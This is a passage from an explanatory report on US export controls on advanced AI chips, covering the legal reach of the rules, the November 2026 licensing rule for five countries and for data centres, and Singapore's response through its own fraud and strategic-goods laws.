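# How third-country governments respond to US AI chip export controls

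## What US chip rules claim abroad, and what other states owe

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how to certain places or people. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep China from getting the most advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers these controls. When it revised the first rules, it justified them by saying that AI models trained on such chips can improve advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants them in order to overtake the armed forces of the United States and its allies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

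Many of these chips never enter the United States. Nvidia, the Californian company that sells most of them, has TSMC make them in Taiwan. Other firms build them into servers, often elsewhere in Asia, and the customer may be in yet another country. A rule covering only exports from the United States would miss much of this trade, so BIS also requires licences for many deals between two foreign countries.

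A third country here is a state that neither imposes the controls nor is their target. Traders in Singapore invoice chips and data centres in Malaysia run them, but neither country's government helped write the US rules, and neither has a general duty to enforce them. Some third countries help anyway, some act only when their own laws are broken, and a few threaten companies that comply with the US rules.

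### How American law reaches a chip in another country

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), in which the key phrase is "subject to the EAR". *Part 734*, which covers the regulations' scope, lists several ways an item can meet that description.

The simplest basis for US jurisdiction is origin. The regulations cover US-origin goods wherever they are. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers* (2015) advises foreign traders that these goods stay under the regulations however many times they change hands.

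A foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if controlled US components make up more than a set share of its value. The threshold is usually 25%, but it is 10% for the most heavily embargoed destinations and zero for some powerful computers.

The foreign direct product rule is the most important route to US jurisdiction over AI chips. It covers items made entirely abroad if they were produced with listed kinds of American technology or software. It also covers items from a foreign factory whose essential equipment, including testing machines, is itself the product of such technology. The version for advanced computing applies to chips that also meet the technical description on the US control list, whatever their destination. Leading chip factories all use American design software or machinery, so the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip they make, whoever designed it. The law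 firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), noted that BIS kept this worldwide scope when it rewrote the rules in November 2026.

Being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that a sale needs a licence. That depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. It also depends on the kind of movement, and BIS controls three:

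- an export, which is a shipment out of the United States;
- a re-export, which is a shipment from one foreign country to another;
- an in-country transfer, which is a change of user or use inside a single foreign country.

The rules can also apply to transfers within a single country. A data-centre owner in Johor who sells a rack of servers to another firm there may need the US government's permission. When goods pass through one country on the way to another, BIS treats them as going to their final destination.

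For years, the rules had one large exception, for remote access. In 2009 BIS advised that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company in Beijing could therefore lawfully use a chip in Malaysia that nobody could lawfully ship to it. The November 2026 rule narrowed that exception.

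### From October 2022 to May 2026

The October 2022 rule added advanced chips and computers containing them to the control list, and it restricted Chinese supercomputers. Because the rule targeted China, Chinese buyers could get around it by shipping chips through another country or buying them through a subsidiary abroad.

In October 2023, BIS extended the licence requirement to a much longer list of destinations, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, with a presumption of approval for most of the added countries. It also required a licence for sales to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Both changes took effect on 17 November. The headquarters test applies even when the buyer is in a third country that is not on the list. Singapore and Malaysia were not on it, so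 a locally owned firm there could still buy without a licence, but a Chinese company's subsidiary there needed one.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further. Its AI Diffusion Rule set up a worldwide licensing system with restrictions that varied by country according to perceived risk, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration dropped it 48 hours before that date, calling its requirements burdensome, the research company Kharon reported. Industry and US allies had both protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster.

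The way BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule caused a year of confusion. It announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text on the books. The rule had also moved the 2023 headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips into the new worldwide section, and Crowell & Moring (2026) describe real uncertainty in the trade about whether BIS was still enforcing that requirement. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could argue, though not very convincingly, that it could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence. Congress's audit office later decided, in GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that the press release was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress.

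BIS answered on 31 May 2026 with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that sellers had needed a licence for such buyers since November 2023 and still did, wherever the buyer was located. Greenberg Traurig (2026) explained that a delivery address in Singapore, the Emirates or Malaysia therefore does not determine whether an exporter needs a licence. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) clarified that the requirement covered complete servers as well as bare chips. Genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

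*What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that Beijing criticised the guidance, while lawyers told the *South China Morning Post* that it clarified an old rule more than it made a new one. The lawyers seem right about the law, but some sellers had evidently behaved as if the requirement had lapsed. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) relays a Reuters report in which one unnamed supply-chain source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips went through the gap. An estimate from a single anonymous source should carry little weight. Nvidia told Reuters that the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter, so it is hard to believe that the biggest seller was confused, though resellers and server makers may have been.

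### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules that apply to people abroad from its power to enforce those rules there, for example by searching a warehouse, seizing a crate or arresting somebody. The classic authority on both powers is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided whether Turkey could try a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas. The court gave states wide latitude to apply their laws to people and events outside their territory, but said that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it.

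How far the United States may extend its rules is disputed. Few object when it regulates American companies or goods leaving American ports. Its authority is harder to establish when a Singaporean trader sells a Malaysian firm a chip that TSMC made in Taiwan. The American connection is a machine or software used in the factory, several sales earlier. The United States has two reasonable arguments for regulating such a sale. States have long claimed authority over foreign conduct that threatens their security, and a manufacturer that wants American tools can be expected to accept American terms.

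The best-known reply dates from 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment based on US technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that their American origin gave the United States no authority over the Europeans who now held them. The administration lifted the measures within months for political reasons, and no international court has settled the argument. The legal status of the foreign direct product rule is best described as contested.

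The law on enforcement is much clearer. A BIS officer in Kuala Lumpur cannot open a crate unless Malaysia agrees. American law authorises the agency to investigate abroad and to carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that an item is where the exporter said it would be, but it cannot replace Malaysia's consent. BIS partly acknowledges this in its regulations, which commit its staff to follow the host country's laws "to the extent possible".

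Washington can punish violators from home without any other government's consent. It can fine a foreign company, bar it from receiving American goods, or put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need a licence, often refused, to obtain items under US control. It can also indict people, who then risk up to 20 years in prison if they come within reach of an American court. A server maker that depends on Nvidia's chips would be ruined by losing them, so it will usually obey a US rule that its own government does not enforce. These penalties are least effective against shell companies set up for a single deal, because they have no future supply to lose. Those are the buyers BIS most wants to stop, which is why it wants local police and customs officers involved.

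### Why a UN resolution binds and a US rule does not

Almost every state has signed the United Nations Charter, a treaty in which members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions (Article 25). When the Council orders an embargo, each member must therefore enforce it on its own territory, through its own customs service and courts, even if it dislikes the policy.

No state has made a comparable promise about BIS rules. The US adopted its chip controls unilaterally, without a UN resolution. There won't be one, because China has a permanent seat on the Security Council and can veto it.

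The multilateral regimes, groups of states that agree on common lists of goods to control, fall between these two. The main one for electronics is the Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 members. Its lists are political commitments, which each member writes into its own law and applies through its own licensing decisions. Any change to the lists needs consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block it. BIS set its AI chip thresholds on its own. In response to public comments, it said it shared the worry that unilateral controls create an "unlevel playing field" for American companies.

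International law still allows a third country to help enforce the US rules, for example by passing a matching law, sharing customs records or admitting American inspectors. The limits on this help come from domestic law. Customs officers need a legal power to hold a shipment, and a US request does not normally give them one. If the goods and paperwork are lawful under local law, an officer who seizes the shipment may be acting illegally.

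### One order of servers, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a trading company in country A sells 500 AI servers. A manufacturer in country B assembles them with Taiwanese-made chips roughly as powerful as Nvidia's H200, a strong but no longer leading model. The servers go to a data-centre company in country C, which is locally owned on paper, and a few weeks later they leave for a buyer in Shenzhen. The trader planned this from the start without the manufacturer's knowledge. BIS does not require a licence for any of the three countries based on destination alone.

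**The invoice, in A.** The servers never enter country A. Issuing an invoice there does not need a re-export licence, because a re-export means an actual shipment or transmission. But the US regulations also forbid anyone to sell or finance a controlled item while knowing that a violation is about to occur. The trader does know, so under US law the offence begins at this stage. Country A has no obligation to the United States, and its customs officers have no cargo to inspect. But if the trader lied to the manufacturer about the real buyer, that may well be fraud under A's own law, which A can prosecute. Singapore has brought charges of this kind.

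The chips' arrival in B for assembly and the finished servers' departure are both re-exports, because the foreign direct product rule makes these Taiwanese chips subject to the EAR. If the manufacturer had known that the servers would go on to Shenzhen, it would have needed a licence for China before shipping them, since a planned stop in C does not change the destination. It needs none because it believes that C is the final destination. BIS still expects it to look into warning signs, and knowledge in the regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so a manufacturer that avoids asking is not safe. The US could cut off a careless manufacturer's supply. Country B has to apply only its own export law, and could punish the manufacturer only for breaking B's rules. If B belongs to Wassenaar, the servers may need a B licence as fast computers or as encryption equipment, whatever BIS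 requires.

**The delivery, in C.** On the declared facts, this leg is lawful too. (If C were Malaysia, or one of the four other countries named in the November 2026 rule, the delivery would now need an American licence unless the buyer belonged to a US company.) Suppose the data-centre company then quietly transfers 100 of the servers to a Chinese firm's local subsidiary. Because the recipient has a Chinese parent, this in-country transfer needs a licence, which BIS would presumably refuse. C's customs service would not detect the transfer, because the servers never cross the border. BIS might ask to visit and count the servers, but C is free to refuse, and BIS would then have only shipping records and whatever the company chose to tell it.

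The last leg, from C to Shenzhen, is the plainest breach of the four. Re-exporting these chips to China requires a licence, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, set a presumption of denial for such applications. The same rule was more lenient toward chips of the same class shipped directly from the United States. BIS would consider those applications case by case, provided, among other things, that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips and that shipments to China and Macau did not exceed half the volume sold to US customers.

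Country C has no duty to stop the shipment unless its own law imposes one, as Malaysia's now does by requiring a permit. China doesn't owe the United States any help either, and the buyer in Shenzhen has probably broken no Chinese law. American prosecutors could charge everyone who knew, but they would need somebody to arrest the accused. Extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. If C has no chip control of its own, an American request based on the export offence may fail where one based on fraud would succeed.

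If the same servers, with the same false papers, were ultimately bound for Pyongyang, A, B and C would all be obliged to act against the deal. Security Council Resolution 2397, adopted in 2017, bans supplies to North Korea across the customs categories that include computers and chips. A government that knowingly allowed the deal would breach the UN Charter.

### The responses open to a third country

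For a shipment to China, then, the choice belongs to the third country. It can combine several of these:

- Decline to enforce the US rule, while leaving companies free to comply with it.
- Issue advisories that warn companies about the US rule and the price of breaking it.
- Prosecute fraud, false declarations and smuggling under domestic law.
- Require a local permit before the chips leave the country.
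- Align national controls with Washington's, so that a breach of one is usually a breach of both.
- Refuse to help, or go further and penalise companies that comply, through what lawyers call a blocking law.

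## The US case for pressing trade hubs

Officials in Washington accept that a third country may choose whether to help, but many want to influence the choice. They argue that illicit trade in chips concentrates where governments watch least closely, and that BIS cannot police those places alone. They also argue that a government that profits from the trade will not police it well unless it has something to lose. In November 2026 BIS acted on this argument with a rule that singled out five countries and warned the rest.

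### Why the pressure falls on places

Even a leaky export control makes chips more expensive and slower to get, but the price of evading it depends on the laxest transit country with enough capacity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smuggling a server to Shenzhen adds 20% to its price through country X, 35% through Y and 60% through Z. If Z tightens its customs checks, the buyer's price stays the same, because smugglers were already using X. If X tightens, the buyer moves to Y and pays the 35% markup. Strict enforcement in Japan therefore does little good while an easier route stays open elsewhere. Washington wants leverage over several countries at once because closing X alone raises the markup by only 15 percentage points.

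BIS has very few officers abroad to watch these routes. It had 11 in 2025 and ran checks in 60 countries, according to congress.wiki, a site that summarises bills. That June, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended a budget that would raise the number from 12 to 30, as reported in Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The request for fiscal year 2027 would raise it from 25 to more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. The 25 may include funded but unfilled posts, so the number of officers working abroad could be lower.

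BIS requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, compared with $235 million the year before, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports that BIS told Congress the extra money would be "a structural overhaul" rather than an incremental change. The Government Accountability Office found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, but that the bureau had no long-term plan for the workforce it needs.

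Even 65 officers would be thinly spread. With the host country's permission, an officer can count the racks in a data centre, but the owner can move them the next day. The host's customs service is there every day, has legal powers and can see the shipping declarations. An hour of a Malaysian customs officer's time is therefore more useful to Washington than an hour of an American officer's, provided that Malaysia wants its officers to work on chips.

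The economic part of the argument is that a hub has little incentive to enforce the controls. It earns trading margins, bank fees, warehouse rents and taxes on each shipment, and a data centre brings construction work and years of electricity sales. If the chips end up improving Chinese weapons, the harm falls on the United States and China's neighbours. Enforcement would require inspectors, slow cargo and perhaps cause a quarrel with Beijing. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and the standard remedy is to make whoever causes it pay. On this view, a hub that ignores violations is acting out of self-interest rather than hostility to the United States, and Washington should change the hub's incentives.

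The argument is weak because it assumes that everyone agrees on the harm. A government in Jakarta or Brasília that does not regard Chinese AI as a threat will see no harm to anyone, only an American preference that it is being asked to satisfy at its own expense. The argument describes how hubs behave well, but its account of what they owe works only for governments that already share some of Washington's fears.

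### What makes a hub exposed

The features that attract diverters are mostly the ones that make a place good at honest trade.

**Re-invoicing** means reselling goods on paper while they travel elsewhere, as the trader in country A did. Multinationals routinely do this to manage currencies or run regional sales from one office. It also splits the evidence, because the manufacturer's books list a customer in the hub while customs in the country where the goods landed holds the shipping records. An investigator needs both to see that the customer never received anything.

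A free zone is an area, usually beside a port or airport, where traders can bring in goods without paying duty because customs does not yet treat the goods as having entered the country. Traders can store, repack and relabel goods there with less paperwork than for imports, so a pallet of AI servers can leave under a different description from the one it arrived under.

Easy company formation undermines the Entity List, which identifies its targets mainly by name. If a trader can set up a new company in a day or two, with a local resident as its director, and BIS takes months to investigate and list the old one, the list will always be behind.

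Customs services also have little reason to open goods in transit. Much of their work is collecting duty, and these goods owe none. Ports compete on speed, and inspections cause delays. AI servers are hard to pick out too, because from the outside they look much like other servers.

Data centres create a different kind of exposure because they don't require smuggling. A customer in China can remotely use chips that were imported lawfully and remain at their declared location, so even a perfect customs service would find nothing wrong.

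The number of restricted chips diverted through these openings is much disputed. Most of the trade in every hub is lawful, and a place can have all of these features with little diversion.

### Licences for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

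Buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parent companies are headquartered in the United States, but they must file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. There is a reasonable security case for the exemption, because Washington can fine an American parent company or prosecute its managers at home. The exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage, which The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) pointed out on the day the rule took effect. An American cloud company can fill a data centre outside Bangkok while its Thai competitor waits for a licence.

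The rules also restrict chip designers in the affected countries. Factories and packaging firms must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless this is disproved in one of several permitted ways. BIS no longer allows some of these for designers in places that need a licence. A start-up in Singapore that designs its own processor could therefore find it harder to get the chip made in Taiwan, even if it buys nothing from Nvidia.

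BIS also made the rule in an unusual way. It issued an "interim final" rule, which takes effect immediately and is open to comment afterwards, here until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that this form lets the department skip much of the normal process, which includes advance public comment. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

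Domestic politics probably influenced the rule. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, describes a Commerce Department rushing to appear tough after press reports that it had ignored smuggling. The rule came out as President Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping, and Reuters said he often takes action on technology before such meetings. This doesn't make the security argument wrong, but it gives the five governments reason to wonder whether they were the rule's intended audience.

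### The worldwide control on data centres

The other main part of the rule applies everywhere, including in Japan and Germany. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to customers already covered by the 2023 headquarters test. In practice, these are mostly Chinese companies and their subsidiaries.

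Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that the rule does not entirely overturn BIS's old position that renting out a chip is not an export. The new control applies to the hardware, and the rental matters because it is what the hardware will be used for. A later change of use also counts, so a data centre in Johor that buys chips for Malaysian customers needs a licence if it signs a large Chinese customer a year later. Morrison Foerster adds that this holds even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original sale, and that putting controlled US-origin chips inside a foreign-made server does not exempt them.

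American-owned data centres that are exempt from the five-country licence are still subject to this one. A US cloud company in Malaysia must apply, like any other company, if it rents enough chips to a Chinese firm.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure that BIS uses for the power of AI chips. For a single chip, the definition on the US control list is:

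TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical top speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. In each such operation the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what an AI model's calculations consist of. Bit length is the size of the numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the one that gives the highest TPP counts. The formula has a 2 in it because a multiplication and an addition make two operations. Data sheets normally count both already, so in practice one takes the advertised speed and multiplies it by the bit length. (Nvidia also advertises doubled speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. Those do not count.)

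Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, so a customer passes the threshold with 758 H100s.

| Nvidia chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |

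The Biden administration used nearly the same conversion rate in its abandoned Diffusion Rule, where it described an allowance of 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) as roughly 1,700 advanced chips.

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by industry standards and would fill 95 servers at the usual eight chips per server. If the chips ran for three months at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is around seven times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, but well short of what a leading model takes now. The BIS threshold is low enough to cover customers far below the frontier, but a Chinese games studio can still rent a few dozen chips as before.

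An operator cannot get under the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings, because BIS adds up "linked" data centres, meaning those that share work over a network as one system. But a customer may be able to stay under it by renting from several operators. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators would seem to be below the threshold at each, and none of the five would necessarily know about the others.

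The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products to show users, because BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. Large Chinese internet companies run a great deal of this software for customers outside China, so the exemption spares them a lot of disruption. It could also be hard to police, since the same chips can train language models and an inspector cannot tell by looking at them which task they are used for.

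Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", so they may be unable to buy their next generation of chips. BIS will consider applications case by case, so it has not banned Chinese customers outright. The rule is still somewhat unfair to operators, who signed these contracts when BIS's published advice was that remote access fell outside its rules. Morrison Foerster call some of what BIS now asserts about the legality of those earlier deployments "contestable".

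### From punishing companies to punishing countries

BIS also wrote a warning to governments into the rule. The Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and will consider:

- restrictions on what the United States imports from them;
- new licence requirements for advanced chips;
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system;
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign persons involved.

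Only the last of these targets the people who broke the rule. Import restrictions would hit a country's other industries, perhaps including furniture makers with no connection to AI chips. A lower status could have even broader effects. BIS sorts countries into groups that determine which goods need a licence and which exceptions a seller can use, so a demotion could also delay deliveries of aircraft parts or laboratory equipment.

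Supporters of pressing trade hubs consider this breadth an advantage. When BIS lists a shell company, the hub loses almost nothing, because the owner can open another and keep paying fees. If the whole country might lose access to chips, or some of its access to the American market, its finance ministry has a reason to care what goes through its free zones. So do honest data-centre companies, which have billions of dollars at stake and access to ministers. The hub's own government and industry would then help Washington find smugglers that its few officers abroad cannot.

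The threat has a drawback even if Washington never carries it out. The passage contains no test for what counts as toleration, so Washington could mistake a government that lacks the legal power to seize a shipment for one that has the power and prefers not to use it. Punishing the wrong government would harm a country that might otherwise have helped. The uncertainty may be deliberate, since a government that does not know what counts as toleration may act more cautiously.

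BIS has also been getting tougher on companies. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that penalties before the Trump administration "were anemic" (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The think tank CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that government training and outreach have slowed while penalties have risen. This combination is ill-suited to a policy that expects a small reseller in Jakarta to trace its customers' ultimate owners under a 132-page American rule.

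### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to go further or to put parts of the policy into statute. The House bill H.R. 4505 would create a five-year programme, starting within 90 days of enactment, to station at least 20 export control officers at US embassies and consulates. The officers would check how buyers use sensitive items and work with host governments to stop diversion. Congress.wiki records no progress on the bill since July 2025. BIS has since sought more officers than the bill's minimum in its budget requests, but these do not bind future administrations as a statute would.

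The Remote Access Security Act would address the legal gap behind the November rule by giving BIS explicit authority over remote access, so the bureau would no longer have to regulate rentals through controls on the hardware. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. Other pending legislation could raise the fines for violations, according to CSIS.

Any bill that has not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Late in a session, sponsors often try to attach their bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes in December.

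### Washington sells to China too

Recent US policy gives hub governments an obvious objection to this case. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to consider direct sales to China of some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. *BIS Export Controls* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes this change as a relaxation. A Malaysian minister could fairly ask why Malaysia should spend money to stop small shipments of H200s if Nvidia may sell them directly to a company in Shanghai.

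The American reply is that licensed sales are supervised. Under the January conditions, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires laboratory tests, limits volume, and requires the Chinese recipient to screen its customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised remote access. The applicant must also provide a list of remote users that are located in, or have parent companies from, eight countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The US government then knows who has the chips and roughly how many there are, which it doesn't learn about smuggled servers, and it can stop approving more sales.

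A better reply is that the January policy covers only chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, which includes the H200 (15,832) but not the B200 (36,000). American policy is consistent for the newer and much stronger chips, which hubs can obtain but China lawfully cannot.

For the H200 itself, the retort seriously weakens the US case. The chip is just as useful to a Chinese weapons laboratory whether it is licensed or smuggled, and the permitted volume, up to half of what American customers buy, could be very large. Trump also announced in December 2025 that the United States would take a quarter of the proceeds from these sales, which makes it harder to argue that the policy is only about security. Some of the firmest supporters of pressure on hubs agree with the critics here. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would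 let Congress block such sales. Committee members who back the bill can press Malaysia without contradicting themselves, which is harder for an administration that allows the sales.

### Why these five

The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) objected the day after the announcement that BIS never explains why Brazil is in the same group as four Southeast Asian hubs. It guessed that the reason was the port of Pecém, on the north-eastern coast, where TikTok, whose parent ByteDance is Chinese, has announced a large data centre.

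That guess fits the structure of the rule fairly well. Much of TikTok's computing goes into recommending videos, which the worldwide data-centre control exempts. That control might not apply if a Brazilian company bought the chips and ran them for TikTok. Before November, the company could have bought them without a licence, but under the new country requirement it would need one. But this concern involves one customer at one site, and BIS has imposed the licence requirement on every non-American buyer in Brazil.

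A partial defence is that the five countries are additions to an older list. Chip exports to the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam already needed licences under the 2023 rule, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has now restored those requirements. The four Asian countries are also clearly connected to the problem, since Singapore invoices a huge trade in electronics and its neighbours have been adding many data centres. A list based on the features of an exposed hub would probably have included most of the same countries.

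The lack of published reasons still makes the policy less likely to achieve its aims. Pressure changes behaviour when the other side knows what would end it. Malaysia already requires a permit for AI chips that leave the country, yet it received the same treatment as countries that don't. If BIS published its criteria, such as the share of end-use checks that fail or the gap between chips delivered and chips installed, a government could work to meet them and get off the list. At present it has to negotiate, as Singapore has begun to do. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that while Singapore's officials discussed the details with the Americans, a spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it does not condone companies that use their association with it to break other countries' laws.

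## Singapore: no enforcement of foreign rules, prosecution under its own law

Singapore settled its position on American chip controls almost two years before BIS put the country on the November 2026 list. The government does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute people who lie in Singapore to get around them. Between February 2025 and November 2026, it charged five people and six companies with fraud, money laundering and related offences over purchases of AI servers. None were charged with breaking an American or Singaporean export control.

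### What ministers told parliament

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model so good that American technology shares fell sharply. Many people suspected that DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through Singapore, where Nvidia billed about a fifth of its sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that US lawmakers urged the White House to impose strict licensing on countries that would not crack down. On 1 February, the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025) quoted a filing in which Nvidia called its actual shipments to Singapore insignificant.

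On 18 February 2025, the second minister for trade and industry, Tan See Leng, gave the fullest early account of the policy in answer to parliamentary questions (PQs), published as the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025). Tan said that Singapore's law follows the multilateral export control regimes and UN sanctions, and that the country has no legal obligation to enforce other states' unilateral controls. But the government expects companies to "take into account" any such controls that apply to their international business, and does not condone companies that deliberately use their association with Singapore to evade them. Singapore Customs helps foreign investigators "to the extent our law permits".

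In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question* (2025), the foreign minister argued that Singapore cannot be bound to enforce every foreign export control, because any of the world's 200 countries could announce one. He said a small state that lives on trade needs multilateral rules and must be able to say the same thing in Beijing and in Washington. But he added that Singapore has its own interest in stopping companies from exploiting its reputation, and that it needs advanced chips for its own use, so it has to consider what the countries that make them require.

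The figure of 200 is a rhetorical exaggeration, since few countries try to control goods that have already left their territory, but the argument holds without it. China now has its own export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. If Singapore accepted a duty to enforce unilateral US controls, it would have no principled reason to refuse to enforce China's, and its customs service could end up applying contradictory rules to a company with customers in both countries.

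Ministers have not always described companies' duties in the same way. Answering a follow-up question that day, Tan said that companies "are expected to abide by" foreign controls, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). This is a much stronger demand, since a company can take a rule into account and still decide to break it. Later official statements went back to the weaker phrase, including the fullest recent one, the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), issued on 12 November 2026. That statement also defined the government's objection more narrowly, as being to evasion "through fraud or dishonest practices". Two other ministries left out that qualification when they responded to the new US rule five days later.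 The differences may be accidents of drafting, but they leave it unclear whether the government objects to a breach of US law that involves no fraud or dishonesty.

### The Strategic Goods (Control) Act

Singapore's main export control law is the Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002. Tan told parliament that the Act's control list follows four multilateral regimes: the Wassenaar Arrangement and three others that cover chemical and biological materials, missiles and nuclear supplies. Singapore belongs to none of them and copies their lists by choice. Separate import and export regulations implement UN sanctions.

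According to Tan, a person can break the Act by exporting listed goods or moving them through Singapore without a permit, giving false information, or brokering a deal in listed goods without a permit or registration. The brokering offence can cover sales in which the goods never enter Singapore, as is the case for most Nvidia products billed there. The Act also has a catch-all control for unlisted goods, but it applies only to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them, so it does not cover a Chinese company that wants chips to train a chatbot.

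Whether AI servers are on the list at all depends on an old way of measuring computers. Wassenaar's test for fast computers is adjusted peak performance (APP), with a threshold of 70 in recent versions of the list:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's speed in trillions of 64-bit operations per second. W is a weight, which is 0.9 for vector processors (which work on long rows of numbers at once) and 0.3 for all others. Nvidia's H100 performs about 34 trillion such operations per second, so a server with eight of them has an APP of at least 8 × 34 × 0.3, or about 82. That is over the threshold, so the server should need a Singapore permit.

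But AI models hardly use 64-bit numbers, and Nvidia has removed most of the 64-bit capability from some newer chips. Eight of its B300s, which are far better than H100s for AI, together perform only about 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second, giving them an APP of at most 9. Under this test, an H100 server needs a permit but a more powerful B300 server doesn't, unless another control covers it, for example as encryption equipment. The American measure, total processing performance, avoids the problem by counting whichever number size gives the highest score. Singapore could adopt that measure, but it would then be copying a unilateral control.

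Even where the Act applies, it gives Singapore no particular reason to keep chips from China. The permit system lets officials review a transaction and refuse it on Singapore's own grounds. The ministers' account mentions no obligation for Customs to turn down a civilian buyer in Shenzhen because BIS would. Customs also does not inspect every shipment, but takes a "risk-based approach", according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on Safeguards to prevent diversion of restricted goods*.

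The Act has played no visible part in the server cases. The Singapore Police Force announced the first charges in *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025) and said that Customs was looking into possible offences under two other laws, the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act. It did not explain why Customs was looking at those laws instead. The exporters may have held valid permits for Malaysia, or the servers may not have needed any.

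### The advisory of April 2025

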